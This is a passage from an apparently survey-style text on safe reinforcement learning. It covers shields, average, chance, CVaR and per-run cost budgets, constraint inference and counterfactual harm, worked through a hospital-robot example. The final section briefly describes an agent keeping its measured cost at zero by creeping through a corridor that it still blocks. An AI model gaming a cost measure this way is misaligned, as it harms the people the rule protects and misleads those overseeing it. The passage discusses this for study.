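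Designers keep the number of states manageable mainly by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. In the Pac-Man environment that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used in 2025, every coin on the board doubles the number of states, since it may or may not have been collected. The coins have nothing to do with the ghost, so the shield ignores them, which leaves a little over 100,000 states. Similarly, a shield for the corridor needs the robot's position but not the contents of its delivery. Leaving features out helps less as the list of forbidden side effects grows, because the shield has to track the features that each new rule refers to. A shield can also evaluate only the states within a few steps of the agent while the agent is running, which saves computation but limits how far ahead the shield can detect a dead end.

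Once the shield exists, consulting it is fast. On a model with 87,000 states, the prototype by Heck and colleagues answered about 2,200 queries per second with a simple shield and about 900 with one that it extended while running. These rates include the time spent on simulation. The constructed shields used up to about 430 megabytes of additional memory, while the simple one used at most about 10.

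Physical robots move through continuous space, which has infinitely many states. Some designers divide it into a grid, and a finer grid means more states. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety rules for real robots need to refer directly to continuous positions and movements. Shields for several agents that each decide separately are harder still, because most verification problems in that setting are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

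## Can a budget hold on every run and not only on average?

A shield can enforce an absolute rule on every run, but such a rule does not distinguish ten seconds of blocking from an hour. The budget in a constrained Markov decision process accounts for the minutes of blocking but limits only their average across runs. A hospital may want to limit the total minutes of blocking on every run.

### What an average permits

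Under an average budget of one minute, the hospital robot blocks the corridor on a quarter of its runs, each time for four times the budget. No policy within the budget could do this more often. For a non-negative cost $C$ with an average of at most $d$, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(C \ge kd) \le \frac{1}{k},$$

so an overrun can be as large as one likes if it is rare enough. With a budget of 1, a harm of 1,000 once in 1,000 runs has the same expected cost as a harm of 1 in every run. In the hospital, the first would be a corridor blocked for nearly 17 hours once in 1,000 deliveries, and the second a minute's delay on each.

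*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference between limiting damage on every run and limiting it on average with a small example. An agent can go left, which earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If no run may exceed 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average must not exceed 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability $5/6$ at every step. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the first does exactly 5 units of damage on every run, while the second does none in 17% of runs, more than 5 in 33% and more than 10 in 13%.

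An average can hide differences between runs even when nothing in the environment is random. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum under a limit on average cost. The agents prioritized either safety or the task, depending on the starting position. The average stayed within the limit, but costs varied widely between runs.

Discounting, which makes late harm count for less, weakens even a limit that applies to every run. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per minute, a robot that parks permanently in the corridor at minute $t$ of a shift adds a total cost of only $0.99^t/(1-0.99)$. From minute 459 on, that is less than 1, so the robot would never use up a budget of 1. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) leave costs undiscounted in their safety constraint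 because future threats are often as important as present ones.

### Limits on the bad runs

One repair is to limit how often a run may exceed the budget. A chance constraint requires

$$P(C > d) \le \delta.$$

Under a chance constraint that lets at most 10% of deliveries block the corridor for more than a minute, the robot takes the short route 10% of the time and earns 6.4 on average, compared with 7 under the average budget. But the constraint doesn't limit the size of an overrun, so the robot would again prefer the 40-minute route, which earns 12.

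Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, takes the size into account. It is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 1%. With $1-\alpha$ for the share of runs that count as worst, Chow and colleagues define it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost at the edge of the worst share, and the second term adds the average amount by which the worst runs exceed it. The table compares the measures on the two policies with the same expected cost:

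| Measure | Harm of 1 in every run | Harm of 1,000 once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost above 1 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Average of the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 100 |
| Worst run | 1 | 1,000 |

Both policies satisfy a chance constraint with $\delta = 1\%$, but only the first satisfies a CVaR limit of 1 on the worst 1% of runs. In the hospital, a CVaR limit of one minute on the worst 10% of deliveries allows the robot to take the 4-minute route on up to 2.5% of deliveries or the 40-minute route on up to 0.25%. The 4-minute route now earns a higher reward, 6.1 against 6.015, so the robot no longer prefers the longer blockage.

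A CVaR limit of $d$ also guarantees that at most a share $1-\alpha$ of runs exceeds $d$, but it doesn't cap the cost of any single run. According to *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), two earlier methods with CVaR limits violated their constraints less often than methods with limits on the average. Sootla and colleagues tried a CVaR limit in place of a per-run constraint. It was competitive in two navigation tasks but failed in a robot-arm task, and they concluded that it can leave many runs over budget.

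CVaR can separate large harms from small ones only if the cost function assigns them different costs. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to a robot's speed, which varies by degree, but in the paper's navigation tasks the measured quantity is only 0 or 1. The worst runs are also rare by definition, so the worst 1% of 200 test episodes is only two episodes.

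### Training on a probability

A chance constraint gives a learning agent little feedback, since each run shows only whether a violation occurred. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that training directly on the probability of a violation tended to stall. They instead train on a cost for each unsafe step. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below $\delta$ also keeps the probability below $\delta$.

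This is stricter than necessary. If the expected number of blocked minutes has to stay below 0.1, the robot may take the 4-minute route on 2.5% of deliveries, whereas a 10% limit on the probability of any blockage would allow 10%. However, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) explains that a looser limit, keeping an average share $1-\delta$ of steps safe, is necessary but not sufficient for keeping whole runs safe with probability $1-\delta$. A robot that blocks the corridor for one minute in every ten keeps 90% of its steps safe but breaks the rule on every ten-minute run.

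Mestres and colleagues also calculate what discounting does to the guarantee. For a run with steps $0$ to $T$, the limit on the probability of a violation rises from $\delta$ to $\delta\kappa$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

With 500 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa$ is about 30, so an intended limit of 1% becomes a guaranteed limit of only 30%. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the guaranteed limit is 1.3%. The paper still uses discounting because it worked better in the experiments.

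They trained a humanoid robot to walk, crawl and squat, and a small drone to avoid obstacles, including some that flew towards it. In the simulated squatting task, with five random seeds, their method was safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The policies then ran on the real machines without further training. The theory bounds violations throughout training with high probability, up to errors in the estimates, but the experiments did not use the numbers of runs and step sizes it requires.

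### A total that no run may exceed

The strictest repair is a per-run constraint on the total:

$$P\Big(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) = 1.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists keeping every run within budget as a separate problem from limiting the average cost. Costs are never negative, so a run that goes over budget stays over budget. The constraint is therefore a safety property, and an automaton that counts cost can check it.

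The agent also needs to know how much of the budget it has used. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries per shift and may block the corridor for at most 4 minutes per shift. If its policy depends only on the current delivery, it has to take the long route both times and earns 12, because with any probability of choosing the short route, it could choose it twice and block the corridor for 8 minutes. If it remembers how many minutes it has used, it can take each route once and earn 16.

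McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if any policy can keep to the budget on every run, some deterministic policy that tracks its cost so far is optimal. A hospital robot with a per-run budget therefore does not need to decide at random whether to block a corridor. They also prove that a policy that is optimal for an average or chance constraint can exceed a per-run budget by any amount, and that lowering its budget to prevent this can sacrifice almost all the reward.

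Keeping to a budget on every run can take a lot of computation. Deciding which deliveries justify the blocked minutes is a knapsack problem, in which each item has a value and a weight and the total weight is limited, so the general problem is NP-hard. With two budgets, even finding a policy that keeps to both is NP-hard. The problem is easier when only a few different totals can occur. For instance, a budget of 60 whole minutes multiplies the number of states by at most 61. For more finely graded costs, McMahan and Zhu give efficient algorithms whose policies may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount, provided that single costs are not too large.

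Sootla and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks. Their method, Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), gives the agent its remaining budget $z_t$ as an extra input. It starts at $d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. In their experiments $\gamma_c = 1$, so the agent simply subtracts each cost. Once $z_t$ is negative, a large fixed penalty replaces the task's own score at every step. Any ordinary learning algorithm can train in this modified environment.

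If the penalty were infinite, an optimal policy with a finite total penalty would stay within the budget with probability one. In practice the penalty is finite and training is imperfect, so the trained network has no such guarantee. In a pendulum swing-up task, three algorithms with this modification stayed within the budget on every test run, while Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it on some. In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few runs still went over budget. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of these runs, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 and more, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

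The extra input matters for reward as well as safety. Agents without it left much of the budget unused in the double-pendulum task and did the task worse. The input also lets a single policy work with many budgets. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60.

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) addresses this with Simmer, which adjusts the starting budget as training proceeds. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reports that Simmer has made exploration safer in experiments, but this does not guarantee safety.

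### From which states a budget still suffices

An agent that knows its remaining budget can still drive into a place from which it will have to overspend. Castellano and colleagues compute in advance how much budget each action requires in the worst case. In their setting each step does either 0 or 1 unit of damage, and the requirement satisfies

$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Big[\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a')\Big].$$

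The maximum covers every state $s'$ that can follow, however unlikely, and $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if the step can do damage. The agent may choose action $a$ only if its remaining budget is at least $k^*(s,a)$.

On the hospital robot's short route, the vestibule requires a budget of 4 minutes, because a 4-minute blockage is unavoidable from there. The ramp also requires 4, because the robot could slip. In the hall, driving onto the ramp requires 4 and going back requires 0. The robot may therefore continue if it has 4 minutes left, but must turn back if it has 3. With a budget of 0, the calculation reproduces the ordinary shield.

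The calculation requires knowing which outcomes are possible, but not their probabilities. Castellano and colleagues derive how many trials a designer needs to observe every possible outcome. If each has a probability of at least 1%, about 1,000 trials of each action in each location of the hospital give 99% confidence that all of them have been observed. If the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million, the number rises to about 10 million.

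*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) introduced budget-conditioned reachability, which uses expected costs in place of worst cases. The method first ignores reward and learns the lowest expected future cost from each state, $V(s)$, and after each action, $Q(s,a)$. A remaining budget $b$ suffices in state $s$ if $V(s) \le b$, and the agent may then take only actions with $Q(s,a) \le b$. The agent learns to choose from these actions to maximise reward, so the method needs no Lagrange multiplier.

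If every action has a single outcome, the agent can subtract each cost from $b$ as it goes, and the limit holds on the whole run. With random outcomes this fails. Suppose again that the robot slips in 1% of its attempts to reverse on the ramp. Reversing then has an expected cost of $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$, so a robot with one minute left may drive onto the ramp. If it slips, it needs 4 minutes and has only one. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget by a different rule:

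$$b' = V(s') + \frac{b - Q(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, the robot on the ramp has $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$ to spare. Its new budget is 0.96 if it gets back to the hall and $4 + 0.96 = 4.96$ if it slips. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1, so the limit on expected cost holds. But after a slip, the robot's budget increases to cover the harm it is about to do. In a random environment, the method therefore limits expected cost, as a constrained Markov decision process requires, but does not limit the cost of every run.

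The method learns from recorded data, which suits settings such as ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be dangerous. Brahmanage and Kumar tested it on 38 benchmark tasks in three groups, with average costs of 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. A rival method, CAPS, also stayed within the limit on average in all three groups, but got much less reward in the driving group, with a normalised score of 0.38 against 0.69. Results varied widely around these averages. In one navigation task the mean cost was 0.79 times the limit with a spread of 2.10, which is possible only if some results were far above the limit.

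### Sharing the budget out over the remaining steps

The Constraint Projection Safety Shield avoids this long calculation. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the budget into a limit on each action. If a run has $T$ steps and $R_t$ of the budget remains before step $t$, counting from zero, the shield allows an action only if

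$$c(s_t,a_t) \le \frac{R_t}{T-t+\epsilon}\; g_t.$$

Otherwise it takes a fallback action. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the factor $g_t$, which is at most 1, tightens the limit in dense or quickly changing traffic.

With a budget of 4, a run of 8 steps, $g_t = 1$ and $\epsilon$ left out, the limit rises as long as the agent causes no cost:

| Clean steps so far | Remaining budget | Remaining steps | Highest cost allowed |
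|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

The shield refuses an action of cost 1 at first and allows it after four steps with no cost. (Taken literally, $\epsilon$ would delay this by one step.) After that action, a budget of 3 remains for 3 steps, so the next action may also cost 1. The robot can therefore block the corridor for the last four minutes of the run but not for the first four, although the total cost is the same.

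No run can exceed the budget under this rule, because each action uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget and so cannot push it below zero. Tomashevskiy's theorem is stricter and requires the step limits to add up to no more than the budget. Over eight clean steps they would add up to 10.9, but the argument above does not depend on their sum.

Both arguments assume that each action's cost is available to the shield before execution and that a fallback action within the limit always exists. The hospital example shows how the second assumption can fail. The shield lets the robot enter the vestibule because entering costs nothing. With a budget of 3, the limit after four clean steps is 0.75, but if the robot is in the vestibule at that point, its only action costs 1.

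Tomashevskiy tested the shield in four simulated driving environments, with four levels of change in the traffic. The cost measured how close the car came to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. Adding the shield to a trained driving policy reduced the average collision rate by 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069, but in merging traffic with the most change, the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198. Tomashevskiy compared the shielded policy only with the same policy without a shield, so the experiment cannot show how much the budget rule adds to a fixed safety margin.

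The car's minimum distance from danger also shrank in 15 of the 16 combinations of environment and traffic, for example from 13.88 to 11.50 in one highway test. Tomashevskiy takes this as a sign that the shield intervenes selectively rather than forcing the car to keep large gaps. Smaller gaps may be efficient in a simulator, but they leave a real car less room for errors in its sensors and predictions.

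### Comparing the budget with predicted costs

A shield could detect the vestibule problem if it predicted the cost of everything that follows an action. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that adapt to a new task from their record of earlier episodes, without any change to their networks. Several networks predict the future cost of each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $\hat{Q}(a)$. If $\hat{Q}(a)$ exceeds the remaining budget $B$, the shield multiplies the action's weight by

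$$e^{-(\hat{Q}(a)-B)}$$

and then rescales the weights into probabilities. Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and the agent would choose equally often between two actions with predicted costs of 1 and 5. The shield multiplies the weight of the second by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, and the agent now chooses it about 5% of the time.

The agent can therefore still take an action that the networks expect to break the budget. Kwon and colleagues also tested a version that excludes such actions, and the results were similar in most environments. They prefer the softer version because the predictions can be wrong. Their main theorem bounds how much the margin between the remaining budget and the predicted cost can shrink in one step because of prediction errors. They state that their analysis does not certify that the running system is safe.

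After a few episodes of adaptation, the shielded agent earned more reward than the same agent without a shield in four of five benchmarks, and its average cost was equal or lower in all five. For a simulated four-legged robot, the reward rose from 248 to 324 while the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the cost fell by 81% but the reward fell by 39%. The networks' predictions were least accurate for HalfCheetah, which may have made the shield too cautious. Average costs exceeded the budget mostly when the budget was close to zero, where a small prediction error is enough to exceed it. The results are averages over episodes, so they don't show how often a single episode went over budget.

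## Who decides what counts as harm?

Budgets, rules and shields protect only what someone has specified. The hospital robot keeps the emergency corridor clear because someone attached a cost to blocking it or wrote a rule against it. If nobody thought of the oxygen hose across the long route, the robot can drive over it without penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues accept in their 2018 paper that constraints work well when designers know exactly what an agent must avoid, but they consider them too inflexible as a general criterion for side effects. They compare the standard case of a vase on the agent's shortest path with the task of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A general rule against making the starting state unreachable would save the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. A penalty can outweigh the small gain from walking through the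 vase without outweighing the large gain from making the omelette.

To see how much of this rigidity a budget removes, suppose the shortcut through the vase earns 1 extra unit of reward, making the omelette earns 20 and breaks two eggs, and each broken object counts as one unit of harm.

| Method | Vase task | Omelette task |
|---|---|---|
| No breakage allowed | vase survives | no omelette |
| Budget of 1 | vase breaks | no omelette |
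| Budget of 2 | vase breaks | omelette |
| Penalty of 1 to 10 per object | vase survives | omelette |
| Budget of 0, counting only vases | vase survives | omelette |

A budget of 2 makes the omelette possible, but the agent in the vase task uses the same budget to save a few steps. A budget limits the number of breakages but, unlike a penalty, doesn't reduce the agent's reward for each one. If one agent had to do both tasks within a single budget of 2, it would use the budget on the eggs, which bring more reward. So a budget on a general measure works only if the designer knows roughly how much change the tasks require.

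The last row shows that most of the rigidity comes from counting every breakage as harm. A strict rule against breaking vases doesn't prevent an agent from breaking eggs, but someone has to know that only the vases matter.

### What a list leaves out

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give examples of harms that designers missed. A self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules may still drive fast through a puddle and soak people on the pavement. A cost function that counts only collisions would assign this zero cost. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The designers' tests had not revealed the problem, which appeared only when people in Asia began using the product.

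They give three reasons why such gaps are hard to close in advance. Side effects are difficult to foresee, people use a system in places that differ from those where its developers tested it, and people disagree about what bothers them. These reasons apply whether a person or a language model writes the list.

A specific rule can also be too strict. Self-driving cars in Boston had instructions not to hit obstacles, so they stopped for seagulls that would not move. The developers later gave the cars the option of edging forward to startle the birds.

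### Asking which features may change

An agent could ask its user about possible side effects before it acts. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe the world by features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The agent knows that some features are free to change and others are locked. The rest are unknown, and it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

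To plan, the agent solves the linear program for Markov decision processes with one extra condition:

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.}$$

Since $x(s,a)$ is the state-action frequency, the condition prevents the agent from entering any such state, even briefly. It therefore rules out temporary harm, as Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint does.

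Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user, so the agent first works out which ones could affect its plan. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch. The robot does not know whether it may dirty a carpet, move any of three boxes, or open either of two closed doors. It proceeds as follows:

1. It assumes that all unknown features are free. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
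2. It locks the carpet. The best route now moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both are relevant.
3. It locks the carpet and box 1. The best route moves box 2 and opens door 2.
4. It locks the carpet and both boxes. The best route goes around the boxes and opens door 2.

No other combination adds a feature. Box 3 and door 3 never appear in a best route, so the robot does not need to ask about them. The four relevant features have 16 combinations, and the algorithm can skip 11 of them because it already has the best route for each.

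If the robot may ask about only two features, it chooses the pair with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the reward it loses by not having asked about a better pair. Suppose the carpet route earns 10, the route past box 1 earns 8, the route past box 2 earns 7, and the route around the boxes earns 5. A long detour that changes nothing earns 2. The table shows the worst case for three of the six possible pairs:

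| Robot asks about | What is free in the worst case | Best possible reward | Robot's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet, door 2 | box 1 and door 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Carpet, box 1 | box 1 and door 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Box 1, door 2 | carpet | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The other three pairs have a regret of 6 or 8, so the robot asks about the carpet and door 2. A poorly chosen question would reduce the robot's reward but not its safety, because everything it did not ask about stays locked.

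Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random grids with ten carpets each. Its questions were as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it found them faster. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when it could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The user can also declare a door "revertible", meaning it may be open during the task but must be back in its original position by the end. This is a restore constraint, so the user can choose between the two kinds of protection for each feature. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an agent that has no safe policy yet. It tries to ask as few questions as possible until it finds one or proves none exists.

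The method assumes that the agent has a complete model of the features and how its actions affect them, and that the user answers correctly. If the model has no feature for whether pedestrians get wet, the agent cannot ask the user whether it may splash them.

### Inferring rules from what people avoid

People often follow rules that they never write down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a way to infer these rules from records of expert behaviour (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). If experts consistently pass up a route with a higher reward, they are probably following a rule against it.

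Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that an expert usually, but not always, picks trajectories with a high reward. With a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs, the probability of a permitted trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted trajectories. Forbidden trajectories have probability zero.

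In the corridor example, suppose hospital porters choose between the same two routes as the robot, with the corridor worth 10 and the long route worth 6. If the corridor is allowed, a porter takes the long route with probability $e^6/(e^{10}+e^6)$, or 1.8%, and the chance that three porters in a row do so is about 6 in a million. If the corridor is banned, that chance is 1. So if three porters in a row take the long route, the method infers a ban.

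When there are many possible rules, the algorithm adds them one at a time. It calculates how often an expert without constraints would use each state, action or feature, and drops any that appear in a demonstration from the list of candidates to forbid. It then forbids the candidate that would rule out the largest share of the expected trajectories, and repeats this until another rule would barely improve the match with the demonstrations. Without a stopping point, it would end up forbidding everything the experts happened not to do.

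Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It detected the obstacle, but also forbade three free squares. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the experts had no reason to make that move. The method can therefore find a rule only if it forbids something the demonstrators would otherwise have had reason to do. An agent with a different task may have reason to do other things, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about whether those are forbidden.

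The algorithm also can't find a rule unless every demonstration obeys it. If one porter cuts through the corridor once, the algorithm can no longer infer the ban. It needs a correct reward function too. If porters take the long route because it passes the canteen, and the reward function leaves this out, the algorithm will infer a ban that does not exist.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of candidates with a neural network that estimates whether each state-action pair is permitted. Training alternates between teaching the agent the best policy under the current constraints and teaching the network to permit what the experts do and forbid what only the agent does. In one test, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile on a rectangular track. It learned to step back and forth on one tile instead of driving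 laps. With constraints learned from an expert who drove properly, the agent matched the expert's performance.

Anwar and colleagues also transferred constraints from a simulated four-legged robot to a different robot and to one with two disabled legs. In both cases, the robot performed as well as experts. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) explains why such transfers can fail. It proves that, under idealised conditions, the method recovers the states from which harm is unavoidable, not just the harmful states. Experts avoid both kinds of state, so their behaviour does not distinguish them.

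In the hospital, demonstrations by the robot that cannot reverse out of the vestibule would produce a constraint that bans the vestibule as well as the corridor. The learned constraint thus already partly acts as a shield. But if a more agile robot that could reverse out used the same constraint, it would be kept out of the vestibule unnecessarily. Qadri and colleagues confirmed the effect with two simulated cars and about 200 demonstrations. The inferred forbidden area was larger for the car with weaker steering and speed control. They add that most earlier experiments used agile robots, for which the two sets of states are nearly the same.

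### Learning without unsafe examples

Many of these methods let the agent break the unknown rules while it learns, or require data from policies that may have done so. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid both in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their program first learns from safe demonstrations how the system moves. It then makes small changes to the expert's actions and simulates the results. If a changed sequence would have earned more reward than the expert's own, the program treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour, since a perfect expert would have chosen that sequence if it had been allowed.

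They compared the method with ICSDICE, which also learns from recorded data but needs additional recordings that may include violations. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the inferred and true unsafe areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The new method averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE averaged 0.425. A planner using the new method's maps still spent 4% to 9% of its steps in unsafe areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the share reached 6% in one maze because the controller cut across corners.

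In five tasks with simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% relative to ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, unsafe steps fell from an average of 82 to 15 in every 1,000. This is a large improvement, but still far from enough for a rule that must never fail.

The method assumes a known reward and near-optimal experts. According to *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), earlier research also tends to assume that all demonstrations come from the same type of expert. Its own method sorts demonstrations into groups with different preferences and looks for the constraints the groups share. In the hospital, this could distinguish some porters' preference for passing the canteen from a ban that all porters obey.

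### Learning costs from complaints

An agent can also learn from people's reactions to its actions. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which the agent starts with no knowledge of side effects, and people penalize it for each one according to its severity. The agent learns to predict these penalties and makes a new plan. The designer sets a slack, which is the most task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects.

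In the corridor example, avoiding the blockage costs 4 units of reward. The robot learns to take the long route if the slack is 4, but with a slack of 3 it keeps blocking the corridor however many people complain. A slack limits how much reward the agent loses, unlike a budget, which limits how much harm it does. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm.

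Feedback also takes people's time, and it can be biased or arrive late. Unless people can judge a simulation or a proposed plan, they can object only after the harm has happened. In the main example of *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model contains no penalty for doing so. Feedback can teach the robot to go around the rug. The paper's other solution is for the user to rearrange the surroundings so that the robot does less damage.

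### Forbidding a state or forbidding the agent to cause it

Even a complete list can lead to bad behaviour if it forbids the wrong thing. The rule $G\,\neg\text{blocked}$ requires that the corridor is never blocked, so a run violates it even if a nurse parks a bed there. If the robot could prevent this by standing in the nurse's way, a shield enforcing the rule might permit no other action. The hospital probably wanted a narrower rule, that the robot itself must not block the corridor.

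Krakovna and colleagues tested for this kind of interference in a small model of a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, and can do so equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Agents scored 0 for interfering and 1 for leaving the dish alone. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, because eating the sushi is irreversible and so they prevented it. They scored close to 1 when the baseline was what would have happened without the agent, because the customer eats the sushi in that case too.

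Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint was designed for a setting in which only the agent changes the world. If other people can act, the constraint also covers what they do. The linear program of Zhang, Durfee and Singh has a similar problem, since it forbids every state in which a locked feature has changed. If someone else is certain to move a box whose position is locked, no policy satisfies the program.

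### Harm compared with what would have happened

A rule against causing harm needs a definition of causing. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted account in philosophy, which holds that an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a chosen default action $\bar a$, such as giving a placebo. If an agent takes action $a$ in context $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

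$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\big(0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\big).$$

Here $U$ is how well off the person is, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default action would have produced. The maximum counts only losses, so benefits in some cases do not cancel harm in others.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments 80% of patients survive, so a cost function that counts deaths assigns each an expected cost of 0.2, and no budget on deaths can distinguish them. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while treatment 1's is 0. An agent that maximises $U - \lambda h$ with any positive $\lambda$ therefore prefers treatment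 1.

By this definition, taking the sushi off the belt harms the customer, and letting the customer eat it harms nobody. In the hospital, a 4-minute blockage causes no harm if nobody needs the corridor during that time. The robot can still account for the risk in advance. If there is a 1% chance that a stretcher arrives and the delay would do the patient 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 1 unit. A dont-disturb constraint forbids the blockage whether or not anyone needs the corridor, so the designer doesn't need to estimate stretcher traffic.

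Measuring counterfactual harm requires a causal model, which is harder to obtain than a list of costs. A trial that compared treatment 2 with no treatment would show only that 80% of patients survive with it and 50% without it. These rates are compatible with any harm between 0 and 0.2, depending on how many of the treated patients who died would have survived untreated. The designer must also choose the default, and Richens and colleagues suggest different ones for different purposes, which might be a placebo for assessing a drug or standard clinical practice for assessing medical negligence.

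A simple comparison with the default can also miss harm that an agent causes. Suppose a second robot was waiting to enter the corridor and would have blocked it if the first had stayed out. The corridor would have been blocked anyway, so by this comparison the first robot did no harm. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that some complicated cases need a version of their measure that depends on the causal path.

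Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, base their definition on what actually caused the outcome. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers define when an action $x$, rather than an alternative $x'$, causes an outcome $o$ rather than $o'$. Both $x$ and $o$ must have happened, and $x$ must contain nothing superfluous. There must also be a set of other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that

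$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\; O = o'.$$

This means that if the agent had done $x'$ and the variables in $W$ had kept their actual values, the outcome would have been $o'$. In the example, the second robot actually stayed outside. If we hold its position fixed and the first robot also stays out, the corridor is clear, so the first robot caused the blockage. The definition also handles the winding road, where the car would crash if the agent did nothing. If we hold fixed the fact that the car did not crash, the agent is responsible for spilling coffee on the seats.

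### Low cost, same harm

Maximising reward gives an agent an incentive to keep the measured cost low without avoiding the harm. For example, if a designer defines blocking as standing still in the corridor, the robot can block it for 4 minutes by creeping along, at zero measured cost.

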